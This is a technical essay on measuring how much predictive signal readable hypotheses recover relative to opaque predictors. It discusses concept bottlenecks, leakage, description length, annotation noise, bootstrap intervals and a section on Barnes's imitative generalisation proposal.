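Real hypotheses overlap, so the R² of a list isn't the sum of its hypotheses' separate R² values. In the restaurant reviews that Movva and colleagues studied, the separate R² values of the 15 significant hypotheses sum to 4.69, while the whole list of 20 has an R² of 0.76. The hypothesis about dissatisfaction with service, staff or management has an R² of 0.61 by itself, about 80 percent of the whole list's. For headlines, by contrast, the best single hypothesis has an AUC of 0.58 and the whole list 0.69, so one hypothesis provides only about 40 percent of the list's improvement over guessing, measured by AUC.

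### Measured curves for speeches and preferences

The congressional speeches allow only a rough comparison between 20 and 100 hypotheses, because the regression for the 100 also included counts of 300 phrases that earlier research had linked to one party or the other. The 20 hypotheses had an AUC of 0.70. When Movva and colleagues generated 100, the 33 significant ones and the phrases together reached 0.74. The phrases alone reached 0.61, and 28 of the 33 hypotheses remained significant alongside them.

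Under the same assumptions as before, this corresponds to a rise in R² from 0.12 to 0.17, or about 40 percent. Going from 20 to 100 features would raise R² by 44 percent if the importance of the kth feature fell as 1/k, and by 2 percent if it fell as 1/k². The speeches therefore look more like the 1/k case, which has a long tail, although some of the increase may come from the phrases.

*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon et al., 2025) provides a cleaner curve with three points. GPT-4o compares texts, such as chatbot responses, and proposes features that describe them. A smaller language model then selects the features that best help it reconstruct the texts. To predict which of two responses people preferred, the researchers had GPT-4 rate the responses from 1 to 10 on each feature and fitted a linear model to the ratings. They used the datasets HH-RLHF, whose responses were written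 by language models, and SHP, whose responses were written by people.

The table gives each measured accuracy. It also gives that accuracy converted to R² and divided by the R² with 50 features, for comparison with the two theoretical patterns.

| Features | Accuracy, HH-RLHF | Accuracy, SHP | Share of final R², HH-RLHF | Share of final R², SHP | Expected with 1/k | Expected with 1/k² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
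| 5 | 63.6% | 61.9% | 60% | 47% | 51% | 90% |
| 14 | 65.5% | 65.8% | 76% | 80% | 72% | 97% |
| 50 | 68.1% | 67.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both datasets are much closer to 1/k. However, the selection step ignores people's preferences, so the curve for a list chosen to predict them would probably rise faster at the start. On HH-RLHF, 14 expert-written features reached 68.9 percent, more than the 50 automatic ones. The table also has no opaque predictor trained on the same data, so we can't tell from it how far either curve is from its ceiling.

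One result was worse with more features. Bravansky and colleagues also used each SHP model to choose the best of several new responses, and GPT-4 Turbo compared the chosen response with a random alternative. The chosen response won 68.5 percent of the time with 14 features but only 55 percent with 50.

### Concept bottleneck models

Researchers who work with images often build the readable list into the network. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts named concepts, such as "curved beak", and then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. The number of concepts sets the width of the bottleneck.

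*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) gives one point on such a curve, for a network that detects pain from sheep's faces. It measures performance with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.524 for a network that based its decisions on eight concept values and 0.609 for one that produced no explanation. The eight values therefore recover 86 percent of the second network's improvement over chance. The scores varied by 0.05 to 0.08 between parts of the data, so the share is approximate.

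Concept values can carry more information than their names suggest, a problem known as *leakage*. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect on a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Widely used models identify the species correctly more than 70 percent of the time, supposedly from 112 concepts, but the best classifier trained directly on human annotations of each photograph was right only 37.5 percent of the time.

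Part of the difference comes from these models' training labels. Earlier researchers took a majority vote over all photographs of a species and gave each photograph the same concept labels, even for parts of the bird that it doesn't show. A network can therefore match every concept label by recognizing the species and reproducing its list. The shared labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs on only about 82 percent of image–concept pairs.

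When Saralajew and colleagues then restricted a network to computing each concept score from small patches of the image, the accuracy that a classifier could recover from the scores fell from 72 to 43 percent. Even then, the scores for wing and tail concepts often depended on the bird's head. A single crowd worker marked each photograph, so more accurate human annotations might well support an accuracy above 37.5 percent. Still, a trade-off curve based on a network's own concept scores is likely to rise too steeply. Using marks from an annotator who sees only the case and the hypothesis makes this less likely.

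Leakage also grows with the number of concepts, because a classifier can combine many slightly informative scores, whatever the concepts are called. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, cite an experiment in which replacing the concepts with random words gave similar accuracy. They therefore compare models that use the same number of concepts per decision. At equal counts, the concepts they extracted from an opaque network with a sparse autoencoder predicted better than those from earlier methods. *Clarity* (2026) argues, however, that even a model with few concepts can be highly accurate while getting the concepts themselves wrong.

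### Questions asked per case

Eight yes-or-no questions can separate 200 species if the answers are always right and each question divides the remaining species about evenly, since 2⁸ is 256. *Information pursuit* looks for such questions one case at a time. After each answer, it chooses the question q that maximizes

I(q(x); y | answers so far)

The *mutual information* is the average number of bits that the next answer will reveal about the outcome. Questioning stops when the prediction is confident enough, so easy cases need fewer questions. The curve's horizontal axis then shows the average number of questions per case.

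The curve can be much steeper when each question depends on the earlier answers than when the list is fixed. If a bird has webbed feet, the next question might be about its bill, and otherwise about the pattern on its wings. Three questions per bird can then draw on seven different ones, and ten per bird can draw on 1,023. A reader can check one prediction by reading only ten answers, but may need the full set of questions and the rule for choosing the next one to understand the whole predictor.

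Each question about a headline provides less information. In the earlier example, a predictor with an AUC of 0.80 reduces the uncertainty about the winner by only 0.22 bits per pair. A good question provides a small fraction of a bit, so confidence may never get high enough to stop early.

### When a hypothesis is worth its bits

Counting hypotheses gives a two-word phrase the same weight as a fifty-word definition. *Minimum description length* counts bits instead. It selects the hypotheses that minimize the total number of bits needed to describe both the hypotheses and whatever they leave unpredicted in the data.

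Suppose a sender has to tell a receiver which headline won in each of 8,800 pairs. Both have the headlines and the same annotator, but only the sender knows the winners. Without hypotheses, each winner takes one bit to send. A hypothesis allows shorter codes for likely winners. The ideal code for a result with probability p has −log₂ p bits, so a winner with a 70 percent chance takes 0.51 bits and one with a 30 percent chance takes 1.74. If these probabilities are correct, the average is 0.88 bits per pair, 0.12 bits less than without the hypothesis.

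The sender also has to state the hypothesis. With a vocabulary of 10,000 equally likely words, each word takes 13.3 bits, so a six-word hypothesis takes 80 bits. Its weight in the regression, at a sensible precision, takes about half of log₂ 8,800, or 6.5 bits, bringing the total to 86 bits. The hypothesis helps only with pairs where it fits just one of the two headlines, which are a tenth of all pairs in this example.

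| Pairs it helps with | How often the matching headline wins | Bits saved | Bits to state it | Shortens the message? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 880 of 8,800 | 60% | 26 | 86 | No |
| 880 of 8,800 | 70% | 104 | 86 | Yes |
| 8,800 of 88,000 | 60% | 256 | 88 | Yes |

A pattern that holds in 60 percent of 880 pairs is very unlikely to be chance if someone proposed it in advance. But stating it here takes 86 bits, more than it saves, because the code allows for 10²⁴ possible six-word sequences. If the sender and receiver already shared a list of 1,000 candidate hypotheses, picking one would take 10 bits instead of 80, and the same pattern would shorten the message. More data also makes it easier for a hypothesis to shorten the message, because the number of bits needed to state a sentence stays almost constant while the number it saves grows. The best list therefore gets longer with more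 data.

Cueva applies this principle to economic theories, for which the main cost is flexibility rather than words. He measures a theory's complexity as

COMP = log Σ max P(u)

The sum covers every possible dataset u, and max P(u) is the probability the theory gives to u after its parameters are fitted to u. A theory that can fit many different datasets has a high COMP.

The number of parameters is a poor substitute for this measure. Cueva compares a two-parameter version of expected utility theory with a two-parameter theory in which people distort probabilities but value money in proportion to its amount. Both parameters in expected utility affect how sharply the value of money levels off, so they partly duplicate each other. In the other theory, one parameter changes the curvature of the probability distortion and the other changes its height. COMP is 1.88 for expected utility and 5.12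 for the other theory, in natural log units.

In simulations where expected utility was the true model, two standard criteria that penalize only the number of parameters selected it 48 percent of the time. Testing on held-out data selected it 68 percent of the time, and minimum description length selected it 99 percent of the time.

The compression version of completeness replaces prediction errors with code lengths:

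compression completeness = (L(baseline) − L(theory)) ÷ (L(baseline) − H)

L is the code length per observation, including COMP, and H is an estimate of the entropy, the shortest average length any code could achieve. Cueva shows that minimum description length selects the theory with the highest compression completeness. This measure gives a single ranking even when one theory fits better and another is less flexible, whereas ordinary completeness and restrictiveness don't determine which to choose.

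A theory can also predict fairly well but still lengthen the code. In one of Cueva's examples, 96 people stated complete strategies for a prisoner's dilemma. One theory, in which people give some weight to what would be best if everyone acted the same way, allowed three of the eight possible strategies, and 55 percent of people chose one of those three. As a strict rule, the theory made the code 6.7 percent longer than treating all eight strategies as equally likely. A version that assigns probabilities to the strategies is slightly more complex, but it made the code 10.7 percent shorter.

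The same formula applies to readable hypotheses if we add the bits needed to state them and replace the entropy with the predictor's log loss. In the earlier example, hypotheses with an AUC of 0.70 save about 815 bits on 8,800 pairs, and the predictor, with an AUC of 0.80, saves about 1,915. Stating 20 six-word hypotheses takes about 1,726 bits, so their compression completeness is (815 − 1,726) ÷ 1,915, or −48 percent. It would be 33 percent with 88,000 pairs and 42 percent with 880,000, almost the same as the ordinary recovered share by log loss.

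The real headline hypotheses are in a similar position, with an AUC of 0.69, 20 sentences and 8,800 training pairs. They can still be true, and 15 of them were significant on held-out pairs, but this code, with its 10,000 equally likely words, uses too many bits for so little data. The calculation also favors the predictor, because it leaves out the bits needed to describe the predictor. At the same precision, the weights on 1,536 embedding numbers would take about 10,000 bits.

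### Why word count misleads

The code above does not count the information contained in the annotator, so a short hypothesis can rely mostly on what the annotator already knows. By word count, "good writing" is simpler than "contains a question mark", which is twice as long. But a one-line program can check for a question mark, while judging whether writing is good requires an annotator to use what it has learned about grammar, rhythm, clarity and taste.

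In the restaurant reviews, a hypothesis's length is a poor guide to how predictive it is. The hypothesis about overall disappointment, which nearly restates the rating, has seven words and an R² of 0.67, while the one about food poisoning has eight words and an R² of 0.02. A search for short, predictive hypotheses will tend to find restatements of the rating.

Curves based on description length are therefore comparable only if they use the same annotator. Repeating the marking with a much weaker annotator could show how much a hypothesis depends on who marks it. Marks for "contains a question mark" should hardly change, while those for "good writing" might become useless. One could also write out the instructions an inexperienced reader would need to mark the cases correctly, and count the words in those instructions instead of the words in the hypothesis.

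### Imitative generalization

A proposal from AI safety research uses people both to judge hypotheses and to apply them. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains a simplified version of an idea by Paul Christiano, who worked on it with her at OpenAI. The aim is to supervise models that have learned more from their data than people could. Instead of trusting an opaque network on new kinds of cases, the method searches for a text z that would let people make the predictions themselves. It chooses the z that maximizes

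log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Prior(z) is how plausible people find the text z before seeing the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability people give to the correct answer y for case x if they assume z is true. The negative log of the prior plus the negative logs of P(y | x, z) over all cases is the length of a two-part message. The prior determines the length of the part that states z, and people's predictions determine the length of the part that encodes the correct answers given z.

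In Barnes's example, the labeled photographs of huskies all have snow in them, but some of the new photographs show huskies on grass. A network could learn that a white lower half means "husky". People find this rule much less plausible than "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf". If both rules fit the labeled photographs equally well, the prior favors the second, and people who read it can recognize a husky on grass.

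The search needs far more plausibility ratings and predictions than people could make, so models learn to imitate people at both. Once the search has found the best text, people use it to label some of the new photographs, and another model learns from these labels to label the rest. The models only have to imitate people on the same kind of cases they trained on.

The prior works best when the rules fit the data about equally well. Suppose people consider the snow rule 100 times less plausible than the wolf rule, a penalty of 6.6 bits. If the snow rule is right about 99 percent of 1,000 photographs and the wolf rule about 98 percent, the snow rule encodes the data in about 61 fewer bits, so it still scores much better overall. The wolf rule would score better only if people considered the snow rule more than a billion billion times less plausible. Better descriptions of huskies would also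 help, if the search can find them.

Finding these hypotheses may be hard. Barnes notes that a search over long texts can't follow a gradient, and that people often recognize a breed more easily from examples than from a description. A text containing everything a vision model has learned would be extremely long, and how long depends on the reader, as it does with "good writing". The sentence about the wolf-like dog is enough for a sighted person, but a blind person would need instructions for calculating edges and shapes from pixels.

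Barnes therefore suggests that z could include a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. A blind person could then use the outputs for fluffy coats and pointed ears without knowing how the network computes them. The notes have to be right. A snow detector mislabeled as a husky detector would perform just as well on the original photographs, so people would have to notice that ears and fur don't affect it. Barnes describes the scheme as a research proposal rather than an algorithm, and whether any text or set of notes could hold all of a model's knowledge remains open.

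### A short list with an opaque part

A model can also keep its readable list short and leave the rest of the prediction to an opaque component. In concept bottleneck models, this component is called a *side channel*. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes versions in which the final prediction uses both the concepts and extra information from the input. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) objects that part of the prediction then depends on nothing readable. Its method instead trains the step from concepts to outcome to imitate an opaque model, which can help the concepts predict better without a side channel.

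In *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) predict a number from a table of features. Their model adds up a separate, readable contribution from each feature, plus one opaque term for everything that depends on combinations of features. To show how large the opaque part is, they divide the R² of the readable part by the R² of the whole model. This ratio is close to a recovered share with the whole model as the predictor.

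They measured this ratio on eight datasets, with and without a limit of eight features in the readable part. With the limit, the ratio fell on four datasets, in one case from 82 to 33 percent even though that dataset had only 13 features. It stayed the same on three and rose on one, where the results varied widely. The accuracy of the whole model hardly changed because the opaque term made up for the missing features, so total accuracy alone would not show that the readable part had shrunk.

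Wang and colleagues also surveyed 57 university students in analytics-related subjects. Each student rated three models from 1 to 5 on how easy they were to understand and explain. One was a linear model with seven features, and another had six features plus an opaque term that made up 10 percent of the prediction. The third was either a linear model with 14 features or a model with six features plus an opaque term that made up 40 percent of the prediction.

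The students rated the short model with the 10 percent opaque term almost as easy to understand as the linear model with seven features, and easier than the fully readable one with 14. The differences were small, and the study didn't test whether the students understood the models. They gave lower ratings when the opaque term made up 40 percent, and in their comments they called that model "vague and not as trustworthy".

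## Statistical errors that distort the recovered share

The recovered share depends on how much the hypotheses and the predictor each improve on the baseline, so an error in measuring either improvement distorts it. Errors can raise or lower the share, and several can affect the same published share.

### Choosing and scoring on the same cases

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 hypotheses that have nothing to do with the outcome, and an annotator labels 500 cases on each one. Chance alone gives each hypothesis an average R² of about 1/500, or 0.002, but the best of the 1,000 typically reaches 0.023. (The number of cases times R² behaves like the square of a standard normal variable, and the largest of 1,000 such squares is usually about 11.5.) If the predictor has an R² of 0.10, this useless hypothesis seems to recover more than a fifth of the predictor's signal.

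The problem is worse for a whole list. If the hypotheses are unrelated to one another, the best 20 would have a joint R² of roughly 0.23 on the same 500 cases, more than twice the predictor's, but would recover nothing on new cases.

One statistical error is to choose a hypothesis and test it on the same data. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect, and brain-imaging researchers call it double dipping. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) gives the example of a clinical trial in which a treatment fails overall but appears to work in a subgroup that researchers picked from the same data.

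Scoring the hypotheses on held-out data avoids selection bias but leaves fewer cases for the test, which makes real effects harder to detect. An effect with a true R² of 0.02 is about 3.2 standard errors from zero with 500 cases, but only 2.2 with 250. *Conditional selective inference* avoids splitting the data by calculating a hypothesis's p-value given that it was selected. Researchers can also shuffle the outcomes at random and repeat the whole search to see how high an R² it reaches by chance alone.

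More cases also reduce the inflation. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies a loop that revises a language model's instructions and scores each version on a small set of labeled texts. When the set grew from 16 to 256 texts, the inflation in accuracy fell by 13.6 percentage points on one task and 12.5 on another, although the first drop could be due to chance (p = 0.095).

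A smaller error remains if researchers fit the final regression to the held-out cases, as Movva and colleagues appear to have done for their main results. Fitting 20 weights to 4,400 pairs adds about 20/4,400, or 0.005, to R² by chance. That is around 4 percent of the R² from their headline hypotheses. With 500 pairs, the same regression would add 0.04.

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) proposes a method that can test thousands of autoencoder units at once, even with only a few hundred texts. Researchers choose a number k, and the method limits the probability of making k or more false discoveries. Real effects may still look too large, because a unit is more likely to pass the test if chance has exaggerated its effect. The share recovered by the selected units therefore still needs to be measured on cases that weren't used to select them.

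### A weak predictor as the ceiling

A ceiling that is too low makes the share too high. For headlines, the effect can be large. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* compares several predictors on the same 2,892 held-out pairs of Upworthy headlines. The last column below shows the share that an invented list of hypotheses with 65 percent accuracy would seem to recover with each predictor as the ceiling.

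| Predictor | Accuracy | Recovered share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regression on words and two-word phrases | 69.4% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted without training on clicks | 72.1% | 68% |
| Regression on embeddings | 74.6% | 61% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, trained to predict click rates | 82.7% | 46% |
| The same model, trained on counts of views and clicks | 87.4% | 40% |

Movva and colleagues measure how much signal their hypotheses lose relative to a regression on embeddings. On the pairs in the table, such a regression achieves about two thirds of the best model's improvement over guessing. If the same were true of their pairs, their 20 headline hypotheses would recover at most about 47 percent of the available signal, not 71 percent.

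The gap is probably smaller on the pairs that Movva and colleagues use, though, because those include close contests that depend mostly on chance. The pairs in the table come from experiments with a statistically significant difference in clicks, one pair per experiment. Fine-tuning a language model also doesn't guarantee a good ceiling. In *LOLA* (2024), a regression on embeddings picked the best headline in 46.28 percent of Upworthy experiments, and a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model did only slightly better, at 46.86 percent. In *Comparative Analysis of Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026), a much smaller fine-tuned model did worse than the embeddings, at 35.70 percent against 42.79 percent.

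To avoid setting the ceiling too low, researchers should train several kinds of predictor and use the best one. They should choose it on validation data, because choosing it on the held-out cases would overstate its accuracy and make the share slightly too low. The ceiling may still be too low, so it helps to report each share with the name of the predictor that set the ceiling.

### The same case in both splits

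Leakage can push the share in either direction. Suppose a large network is right about 70 percent of new headline pairs and a 20-weight regression on the hypotheses is right about 60 percent, so the true share of the gain over chance is one half. If a tenth of the held-out pairs also appear in the training data, the network can memorize their winners, which raises its measured accuracy to 73 percent. The regression has too few weights to memorize them and stays at about 60 percent. The measured share falls to 10/23, or 43 percent.

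The hypotheses can also benefit from leakage. Several teams have published findings about the Upworthy archive, and a language model that writes hypotheses about the same headlines may have been trained on those findings. If this raises the hypotheses' accuracy from 60 to 63 percent and doesn't help the predictor, the recovered share rises to 65 percent.

To prevent the first kind of leakage, researchers have to split the data by whatever recurs. Movva and colleagues cut long congressional speeches into ten-sentence pieces and kept all the pieces of a speech in the same set. Ludwig and Mullainathan split by defendant because the 81,166 arrests in their data involved only 42,353 people.

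*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* splits its data by date, training on experiments from before October 2014 and testing on later ones. This is closer to how an editor would use a predictor, but a headline that Upworthy reused after the cutoff could still appear in both sets unless someone removes it. No split helps if a language model's training data includes information about the held-out cases. Avoiding that problem requires test data that became public after the model was trained.

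### Noisy ratings

Random errors in the marks usually lower the share. In the mug shot study, two people's ratings of how well-groomed the same defendant looked had a correlation of only 0.14. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore averaged about 10.8 ratings for each photograph in the validation set. The *reliability* of such an average, the fraction of its variation that isn't rating noise, is

reliability = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

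where k is the number of ratings and r is the correlation between single ratings. With k = 10.8 and r = 0.14, the reliability is 1.51/2.37, or 0.64. The well-groomed feature had an R² of 0.0247 with the network's predictions, so without rating noise it would have been about 0.0247/0.64, or 0.039. This correction is the author's own calculation from the published figures. Ludwig and Mullainathan report only the uncorrected value.

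| Ratings per photograph | Reliability | Expected R² with the network's predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| 3.2 (training set) | 0.34 | 0.013 |
| 10.8 (validation set) | 0.64 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.034 |
| No rating noise | 1 | 0.039 |

The same correction applies to judges' decisions, where it raises the feature's R² from 0.0021 to 0.0033 and its share of the network's signal from 6 to 10 percent.

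Noise also distorts comparisons between features. Single ratings of skin tone had a correlation of 0.765, so one rating per photograph was enough. With one rating each, skin tone would keep about three quarters of its R² and grooming only 14 percent, even if both mattered equally to judges.

The formula assumes that raters make independent errors. If they all mistake poor lighting for poor grooming, averaging their ratings doesn't remove the error, and their agreement makes the ratings look more reliable than they are. Asking a language model the same question ten times has this problem, because the answers are likely to repeat a mistake.

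R² corrected for measurement error estimates how much the property itself would predict if people could measure it perfectly. Someone who plans to make predictions with the ratings they have needs the uncorrected R².

Annotation errors that depend on something else in the text can raise or lower the result. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that if annotation errors correlate with other variables in a regression, the estimates stay wrong however much data there is, even if the average error is small. Suppose 100 of 1,000 headlines mention surprise and win half of their contests, like most other headlines. The annotator marks all 100 correctly, but also marks 50 that mention a video instead, and those win 60 percent of their contests. The annotator is right about 95 percent of the headlines, but the marked ones win 53.3 percent of the time, so surprise seems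 to attract clicks.

### Annotators that guess the outcome

A language-model annotator may associate certain headlines with more clicks. If this association influences its labels in unclear cases, the labels contain predictive signal that the hypothesis doesn't.

Suppose the sentence "has an unusual rhythm" has nothing to do with clicks. In 30 percent of pairs, the annotator can't tell which headline fits the sentence better, so it chooses the one it expects to be more popular. If it guesses as well as Claude Opus 5.5 does in the table above, it picks the winner in 72 percent of these pairs and, by chance, in half of the others, which makes 56.6 percent overall. The sentence would then seem to recover 18 percent of the signal captured by the best predictor in that table, even though it has none.

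Researchers who study concept bottleneck models call this *task leakage*. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines it with the inequality

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's version of it and Y is the outcome. I is mutual information, so the inequality means that the model's marks reveal more about the outcome than correct marks would. Such leakage can make predictions more accurate, but it shouldn't count towards the recovered share because no sentence describes it.

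Yes-or-no marks protect only partly, because twenty marks on a headline could all reflect one overall judgment about how clickable it is. Similarly, the bird networks that Saralajew and colleagues studied can infer concepts from the species.

Several tests can reveal such leakage:

- **Sentences that shouldn't predict anything.** *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) sorts concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the outcome, then predicts the outcome from the least related ones. If a model's versions of these concepts predict better than the true values, they contain leaked information. For headlines, careful human marks could stand in for the true values.
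- **Human marks in place of the model's.** *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy above what the best possible predictor could achieve with the true concepts. If careful human marks lower the accuracy, the model's marks probably contained leaked signal. If they raise it, noise or misunderstanding was the bigger problem.
- **Edited cases.** Saralajew and colleagues covered the part of a bird that a concept refers to, and found that the concept scores of one common type of model hardly changed. With headlines, a researcher could delete the question and check whether the mark for "asks a question directly to the reader" changes from yes to no.

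Annotation errors are easier to prevent than to correct. The annotator should mark one headline at a time and not know that the study is about clicks. Movva and colleagues also prompt the annotator to give evidence from the text for each answer, which probably leaves less room for guessing. Vague hypotheses such as "evokes curiosity" are riskier than concrete ones because they have more unclear cases.

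### Correcting a model's marks with human marks

People can't mark every case, but they can mark a random sample. *Prediction-powered inference* uses the sample to correct the model's marks. In its simplest form, the estimate of an average is

model's average on the large set + average of (human mark − model mark) on the sample

Suppose a language model labels 30 percent of 10,000 headlines as questions. On another 400 headlines, chosen at random from the same source, the model labels 31 percent as questions, while people label 25 percent. The correction is −6 points, so the estimate is 24 percent.

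Without the correction, the model's estimate of 30 percent would have a standard error of only about 0.5 points, but it would be wrong. The 400 human marks alone would give a standard error of 2.2 points. If the model wrongly marks 8 percent of headlines as yes and 2 percent as no, the combined estimate has a standard error of 1.6 points, which is what about 700 human marks alone would give.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general version that multiplies all the model's marks by a number λ. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the model is biased. With a suitable λ, it is at least as precise as the human marks alone, since setting λ to 0 ignores the model. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) shows that the uncertainty from the human sample depends on how much the human marks still vary after subtracting the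 adjusted model marks. Consistent errors are therefore easy to correct, and researchers should collect more human marks for hypotheses where the model's errors are hard to predict.

*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes a related method, *design-based supervised learning*, which corrects a model's text annotations when they are used as variables in a regression. The method requires researchers to choose the cases for human annotation at random, with known probabilities. *Beyond Hard Labels* also finds that keeping the model's probability for each answer, instead of only the most likely answer, can make the corrected estimates more precise. An annotation with a probability of 0.55 then counts as less certain than one with a probability of 0.95.

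These methods can be extended to the recovered share. The R² of a list depends only on how strongly the marks vary together with the outcome and with one another. These quantities are computed from averages, so the human sample can correct them. The corrected R² estimates what the list would have achieved if people had marked every case. This correction would remove signal that leaked in through a model's marks, but it treats the human marks as correct. With a single human rating per photograph, "well-groomed" would therefore still lose most of its R² to rating noise.

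### Overlapping hypotheses

How far the joint R² of overlapping hypotheses differs from the sum of their separate values depends on how they are correlated. For two hypotheses whose correlations with the outcome are r₁ and r₂, and whose correlation with each other is ρ, the joint value is

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2ρr₁r₂) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

If r₁ and r₂ are both 0.3, each hypothesis has an R² of 0.09 by itself. Together they reach 0.18 if they are uncorrelated, but only 0.10 if ρ is 0.8. If ρ is −0.5, the joint R² is 0.36, which exceeds the sum of the individual values because each hypothesis partly masks the other's effect until the regression includes both.

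When ρ is 0.8, the hypothesis entered into the regression first gets credit for an R² of 0.09 and the other for 0.01, although they are equally good. Order also matters for the mug shot features. Well-groomed alone has an R² of 0.0021 with judges' decisions, but it adds only 0.0003 to a regression that already includes heavy-faced and the older variables. The corresponding values for heavy-faced are 0.0042 and 0.0035. Heavy-faced therefore looks twice as important as well-groomed when each is used alone, but about twelve times as important when each is added last.

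Both numbers are correct. The first measures what a person would gain from knowing only that feature, and the second measures what they would lose if it were removed from the list. Researchers should report the joint share for the whole list, and both numbers for any hypothesis they single out. If they need one number per hypothesis, they can use Shapley values. In the example with ρ = 0.8, each hypothesis would get 0.05, and the two values would add up to the joint R².

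### An interval for the ratio

A recovered share can be very uncertain even if its numerator and denominator both look precise. The uncertainty is greatest when the predictor is only slightly better than the baseline, because small changes in the denominator then change the ratio a lot.

The *bootstrap* gives an interval that takes both parts into account:

1. Draw a new sample from the held-out cases, with replacement, until it is as large as the original.
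2. Calculate the errors of the baseline, the hypotheses and the predictor on this same sample, and then the recovered share.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the shares.

The recovered share is the improvement in R² from the hypotheses divided by the improvement from the predictor. Estimating both on the same bootstrap samples matters because their errors tend to move together. Suppose the hypotheses improve R² by 0.010 (standard error 0.004) and the predictor improves it by 0.020 (standard error 0.005), so the share is 50 percent. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the 95 percent interval is roughly 25 to 75 percent. Bootstrapping them separately would ignore the correlation and widen the interval to about 4 to 96 percent.

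Ludwig and Mullainathan use 10,000 bootstrap samples to calculate intervals for their R² values, but a ratio of two R² values needs its own interval. Well-groomed and heavy-faced together recover 18 percent of the network's signal in a sample of 9,604 defendants, and a rough calculation from the published correlations gives an interval of 9 to 28 percent for that share. On the 360 cases that practitioners judged, the network's R² could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.06. Dividing the two features' R² of 0.0061 by these limits gives a share between 10 percent and several hundred percent.

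If the predictor's improvement is near or below zero in some bootstrap samples, the recovered share is meaningless in those samples, and it is safer to report the predictor's and the hypotheses' improvements separately.

The bootstrap should also resample whole groups of related observations. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* resamples experiments, since the headlines within one experiment are not independent. For mug shots, the bootstrap would resample defendants, since the same defendant may appear several times.

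This interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of held-out cases. Another run of the language model might produce a different list of hypotheses, and another training run might produce a better predictor. To include this uncertainty, researchers have to repeat those steps and measure how much the share changes.

### A checklist

1. Remove duplicates, and keep all cases that share a headline, person or document in the same split.
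2. Set aside cases for the final score before anyone trains a predictor or writes a hypothesis.
3. Train several predictors, choose the best on validation data, and name it next to the share.
4. Write hypotheses that an annotator can check against the text, and don't tell the annotator what the outcome is.
5. Add a few sentences that should predict nothing, and check that they don't.
6. Have at least two people mark a random sample, then use their marks to measure noise and correct the model's marks.
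7. Report the joint share of the whole list, with and without any correction for noise.
8. Bootstrap the hypotheses and the predictor together, and give the interval for the share itself.

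## Whether people predict better after reading the hypotheses

A regression shows how well hypotheses predict when software marks every case and weighs the marks. To find out what people can learn from the same hypotheses, researchers can measure people's accuracy on some cases, give them the hypotheses, and measure their accuracy again on new cases:

teachability = (accuracy after − accuracy before) ÷ (predictor's accuracy − accuracy before)

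Suppose readers pick the more popular headline in 60 percent of pairs and the predictor does so in 80 percent. If the readers reach 65 percent after studying a list of hypotheses, they have gained 5 of the 20 percentage points that separated them from the predictor, so teachability is 25 percent.

The recovered share measures improvement over a guess made without any hypotheses, while teachability measures improvement over what people can already do. A hypothesis that every editor knows therefore raises the recovered share but not teachability. People also have to apply and combine the hypotheses themselves, but unlike the regression, they can draw on other things they know about readers that a hypothesis may bring to mind.

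The measure makes sense only if the predictor is clearly better than people. In the mug shot study, the court practitioners' guesses predicted judges' decisions about as well as the network did, so there was almost no gap to close.

### Practice, examples and false sentences

People may improve for reasons unrelated to the hypotheses, such as practice. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of persuasion and deception by language models, cites a finding by Jones and Bergen that people who took a Turing test several times, trying to tell a chatbot from a human, tended to get better at it. If researchers gave people hypotheses about how AI-written text differs from human writing and only compared their accuracy before and after, they would attribute some of the improvement from practice to the hypotheses.

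Randomly assigning people to groups that get different material addresses this problem. The example below uses invented numbers, including a predictor accuracy of 80 percent.

| What the group receives | Before | After | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More practice only | 60% | 62% | 2 points |
| Headline pairs with the winners marked | 60% | 64% | 4 points |
| The same pairs and plausible but false sentences | 60% | 63% | 3 points |
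| The same pairs and the real hypotheses | 60% | 67% | 7 points |

The last group's full gain of 7 points gives a teachability of 35 percent. But people who saw the examples without any sentences gained 4 points, so the sentences added only 3 points, or 15 percent of the distance to the predictor.

The false sentences control for the extra effort and confidence that any convincing list might produce. Hypotheses that the same language model wrote but that failed on held-out data work well for this because they have the same style. False sentences can also make predictions worse. Here, readers scored one point lower with them than with the examples alone, so comparing the real sentences only with false ones would have given a benefit of 4 points instead of 3.

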